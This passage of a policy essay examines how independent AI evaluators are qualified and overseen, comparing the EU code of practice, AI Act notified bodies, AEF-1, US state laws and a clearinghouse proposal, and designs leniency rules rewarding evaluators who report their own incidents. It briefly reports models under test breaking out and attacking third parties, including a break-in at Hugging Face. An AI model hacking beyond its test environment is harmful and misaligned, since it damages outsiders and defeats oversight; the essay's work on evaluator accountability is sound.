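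Anthropic also published a framework for legislation that month. It would require developers to hire independent evaluators, who could publish criticism of the developer's conduct during the review. However, the passages the committee quotes do not require evaluators to disclose their own mistakes. The framework also asks governments to explore licensing evaluators and to provide public or pooled funding. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic said in September that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better.

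### The EU code and voluntary standards

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, an external evaluator is qualified if it has expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, has adequate information security, and has agreed to protect confidential information. Developers that signed the code must normally use such evaluators for the most serious risks. They may go without if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. The code also has developers give some outside evaluators free access to models, as Fortune (2026) reported.

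The code is in use, but it binds only the developers that signed it. A security test on entry might have led someone to check Irregular's network. None of the three tests requires an evaluator to disclose an incident afterwards.

The AI Act lets providers assess their own systems for most high-risk uses, although Fortune reported that high-risk systems, such as those used to decide on loans, must undergo an external assessment. Where the Act requires an external assessor, that assessor must be a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved. A notified body must tell that authority about any circumstances that affect the conditions of its approval, and the authority can suspend the approval. A notified body that discovered a serious weakness in its own competence or security would probably have to report it. This rule is the closest of those for AI assessors to a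 duty to report one's own failures, but notified bodies don't test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is voluntary and relies on disclosure. Its checklist covers an evaluator's ties to the developer, but METR could accurately answer "No" to the question about current employment, which shows how much a narrow question can leave out. The international network of government testing bodies has also issued advice on good practice, but that advice concerns test results, so an evaluator could follow all of it without disclosing that the model had attacked someone during the test.

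### The clearinghouse proposal

Accreditation alone leaves the developer free to choose the accredited evaluator it likes best. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body to take over that choice. Its four recommendations are:

1. Create the clearinghouse, with direct government oversight of AI auditing firms.
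2. Accredit auditors through a formal process with minimum benchmarks and standards.
3. Pay for the system through fees from developers that opt in, so that new auditing firms can afford to enter the market.
4. Have the clearinghouse assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary.

The paper compares this to the oversight of financial auditors, who need accreditation from an independent board. The proposed clearinghouse would have more power than that board in one respect, because a listed company still picks its own auditor. The paper prefers private auditors under federal oversight to testing by a federal agency, arguing that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of agencies. A federal clearinghouse would face some of the same political pressure, so it would also need protection.

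Auditors became much more honest in the Gujarat experiment, which combined random assignment and central payment with re-checks. The clearinghouse would need re-checks as well. Gujarat's factories could not refuse their assigned auditor, but a developer that opts into the clearinghouse could presumably opt out after a harsh report. Congress could reduce this problem by making participation a condition of federal contracts.

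The fund that Tech Policy Press proposed would use a non-profit administrator instead, partly because competitors that pool money can face antitrust problems. Assessors would need a record of adversarial testing and strong internal security to qualify, and they would choose from a list of approved methods. The fund could start sooner because it would not need an act of Congress, but it would have no government power to discipline an assessor that concealed an incident.

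If a clearinghouse assigned evaluators, a developer also couldn't drop an evaluator from future work for admitting its own failure. The evaluator would instead worry about the clearinghouse, which might be embarrassed because it had accredited and assigned the firm. To avoid a self-review threat, a separate body should investigate serious incidents.

### What each scheme requires when the failure is the evaluator's own

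| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | What must an evaluator do when the failure is its own? |
|---|---|---|
| CREST | Operating, mostly voluntary | Answer any complaint under the code of conduct |
| DORA | In force | Nothing under the five tester requirements, though it must have insurance and a test manager is watching |
| California SB 813 | Enacted, with criteria due by January 2028 | Silent |
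| California AB 1405 | Enacted, with registration compulsory from January 2029 | Face investigation if someone reports misconduct, and not retaliate against whistleblowers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Disclose conflicts of interest; the required contents of the report don't include the auditor's own errors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted, but only orders a study | Nothing yet |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Nothing, since no evaluator signed it |
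| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Follow standards that the federal Center would write |
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary for developers | Nothing under the three qualification tests |
| AEF-1 | In use, voluntary | Disclose ties to the developer through the checklist |
| International network's advice | Published, voluntary | State the limits of its results and its conflicts of interest |
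| Clearinghouse | Proposal | Nothing under the four recommendations, though the accreditation standards could add a duty |

None of the AI schemes explicitly requires a warning to affected third parties. This may be because most of them were written with an accountant-like evaluator in mind, someone who reads documents and cannot easily damage a stranger's property. Lawmakers also drafted several of them before the summer of 2026. The Assembly committee analysed SB 813 three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The White House accord came after that disclosure and mentions unintended hacking, but treats it as a risk for the developer to control.

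### Few firms, industry influence and cost

Strict entry rules could leave too few evaluators. Business groups that opposed AB 1405, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called the AI audit market "virtually non-existent". OpenAI and Anthropic kept using Irregular after the incidents, and suspending such a firm could delay safety tests at several developers. A scheme can address this by accrediting firms for one type of test at a time and giving new firms provisional licences. It can also use individual experts. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to Stan's September article.

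Accounting and cyber security firms could add capacity quickly, since they already know how to check a company's controls. Desai concedes that this doesn't automatically qualify them to judge a model's behaviour. Evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are also notoriously hard to build, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

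This is a serious objection to certifying that an evaluator's conclusions are right, but a weaker one to rules on conduct. An inspector can establish whether a network was sealed, whether someone read the logs and when the victim got a warning, even if experts disagree about how to measure a dangerous ability. A scheme could therefore begin with rules on conduct and add standards for the tests later.

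Industry could also gain control of the scheme. The June version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission including the attorney general, a workers' representative and someone from civil society. The Chamber objected that seven people could not know enough about every use of AI. The enacted version drops the commission and gives the work to the agency, which must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consultation with consumer and labour groups is only "as appropriate".

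The Chamber had a point about expertise, since rules written without engineers might be unworkable. But developers' engineers have reason to prefer evaluators that are easy to work with. The agency makes the final decisions, so the risk depends largely on whether it has staff who can recognise a self-serving technical argument. It could also publish the working groups' advice with its reasons for following or rejecting it.

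Money limits what the agency can do. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the law would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The law lets the agency charge registration fees, but if fees had to cover $10 million a year, 50 auditors would each pay $200,000, and ten would each pay $1 million. That would exclude most non-profit evaluators and worsen the shortage. Fees proportional to income would help. A levy on the largest developers would help more, but they would then be paying for the oversight of their own evaluators.

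Evaluations are expensive, and METR relied on free model access at OpenAI. A scheme that banned such access without replacing it would prevent some investigations.

### Accreditation as protection from lawsuits

A developer facing a lawsuit will want to cite a clean report from an accredited evaluator. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a defence in some injury lawsuits if a recognised organisation had certified their models. Such a defence would lead developers to look for the most lenient evaluator.

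The enacted version is more careful. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive, and nobody is liable solely for failing to meet a standard. A court can therefore give credit for a thorough audit and still ask whether the developer ignored an obvious danger.

The same question arises when the evaluator is the defendant. An evaluator that caused a break-in might argue that it had followed every rule of its accreditation. If the rules were weak, this argument would hurt the victim's case. If they required a sealed network and the evaluator had left it open, the victim could cite the breach as evidence of carelessness, which is easier than proving what a competent evaluator would have done without any written rules to rely on. Detailed safety rules therefore protect only careful evaluators, while vague ones mostly protect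 any evaluator that is accredited.

### Penalties that leave a reason to report

An oversight body that suspends an evaluator for every accident will hear about fewer accidents. It needs to penalise concealment much more heavily than accidents, and to tell evaluators this in advance.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an incident costs an evaluator 10 in compensation and lost business, that the oversight body fines it another 10, and that concealment adds a penalty of 20. Disclosure costs 20 and exposure after concealment costs 40, so concealment is cheaper on average when the chance of exposure is below 50 per cent. If the body waives its fine for a prompt report, disclosure costs only 10 and the threshold falls to 25 per cent. An inspector with no other source of information would have to read the logs of 10 out of 40 engagements to create that chance of exposure.

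The waiver has to end once someone else exposes the incident. If the evaluator could still get it by co-operating afterwards, exposure would cost 30 instead of 40, and the threshold would go back up to 33 per cent. British audit fines have this weakness, since firms have received similar discounts for reporting themselves and for co-operating with an investigation already under way.

US aviation has long offered this bargain. A pilot who breaks a rule can report it within ten days to a system run by NASA, which removes names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator may still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension. The protection excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents, and pilots with a recent violation cannot use it.

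Two of these features would need to change for AI evaluators. Aviation can exclude accidents because the authorities will hear about a crash anyway, but a break-in on a third party's server may go unnoticed for months, so the AI rule should cover incidents that caused harm. Removing names would also achieve little, because the field has so few firms that a description of the test might identify the evaluator. The oversight body would therefore have to offer leniency without promising anonymity.

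An AI scheme could protect an evaluator from fines and suspension on these conditions:

- It reports within 72 hours of discovering the incident, and before a victim, client or journalist has exposed it.
- It has already warned the victims it can identify, or does so at the same time.
- It hands over complete logs and names every client that used the same environment.
- It was monitoring its tests as its accreditation required, so that it can't profit from having failed to look.

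The protection should not reduce what the evaluator owes its victims or stop the oversight body from ordering repairs. Some evaluators might use reports to avoid penalties for repeated carelessness, so a second incident from a similar cause within two years could bring a full inspection and the ordinary fine. The body should also extend the rule to failures the evaluator missed. An evaluator that finds a mistake in last year's report should be able to recall the report, as a laboratory would, without losing its accreditation.

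Leniency works only on failures that someone at the firm has recognised. To bring out the others, the oversight body could require the lead evaluator to sign a yearly statement that staff have read the logs of every engagement and reported every incident they found. This would give the firm a reason to look for failures, and a false statement would be grounds for removal even without proof that anyone meant to hide something.

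Reporting to an oversight body would also ease the conflict between confidentiality and warning other clients. Under such a scheme, Irregular would have given the body the names of all four developers in confidence in late July, instead of waiting for them to speak first. The body could then have checked that each developer had been warned, and published the number of affected clients without naming them.
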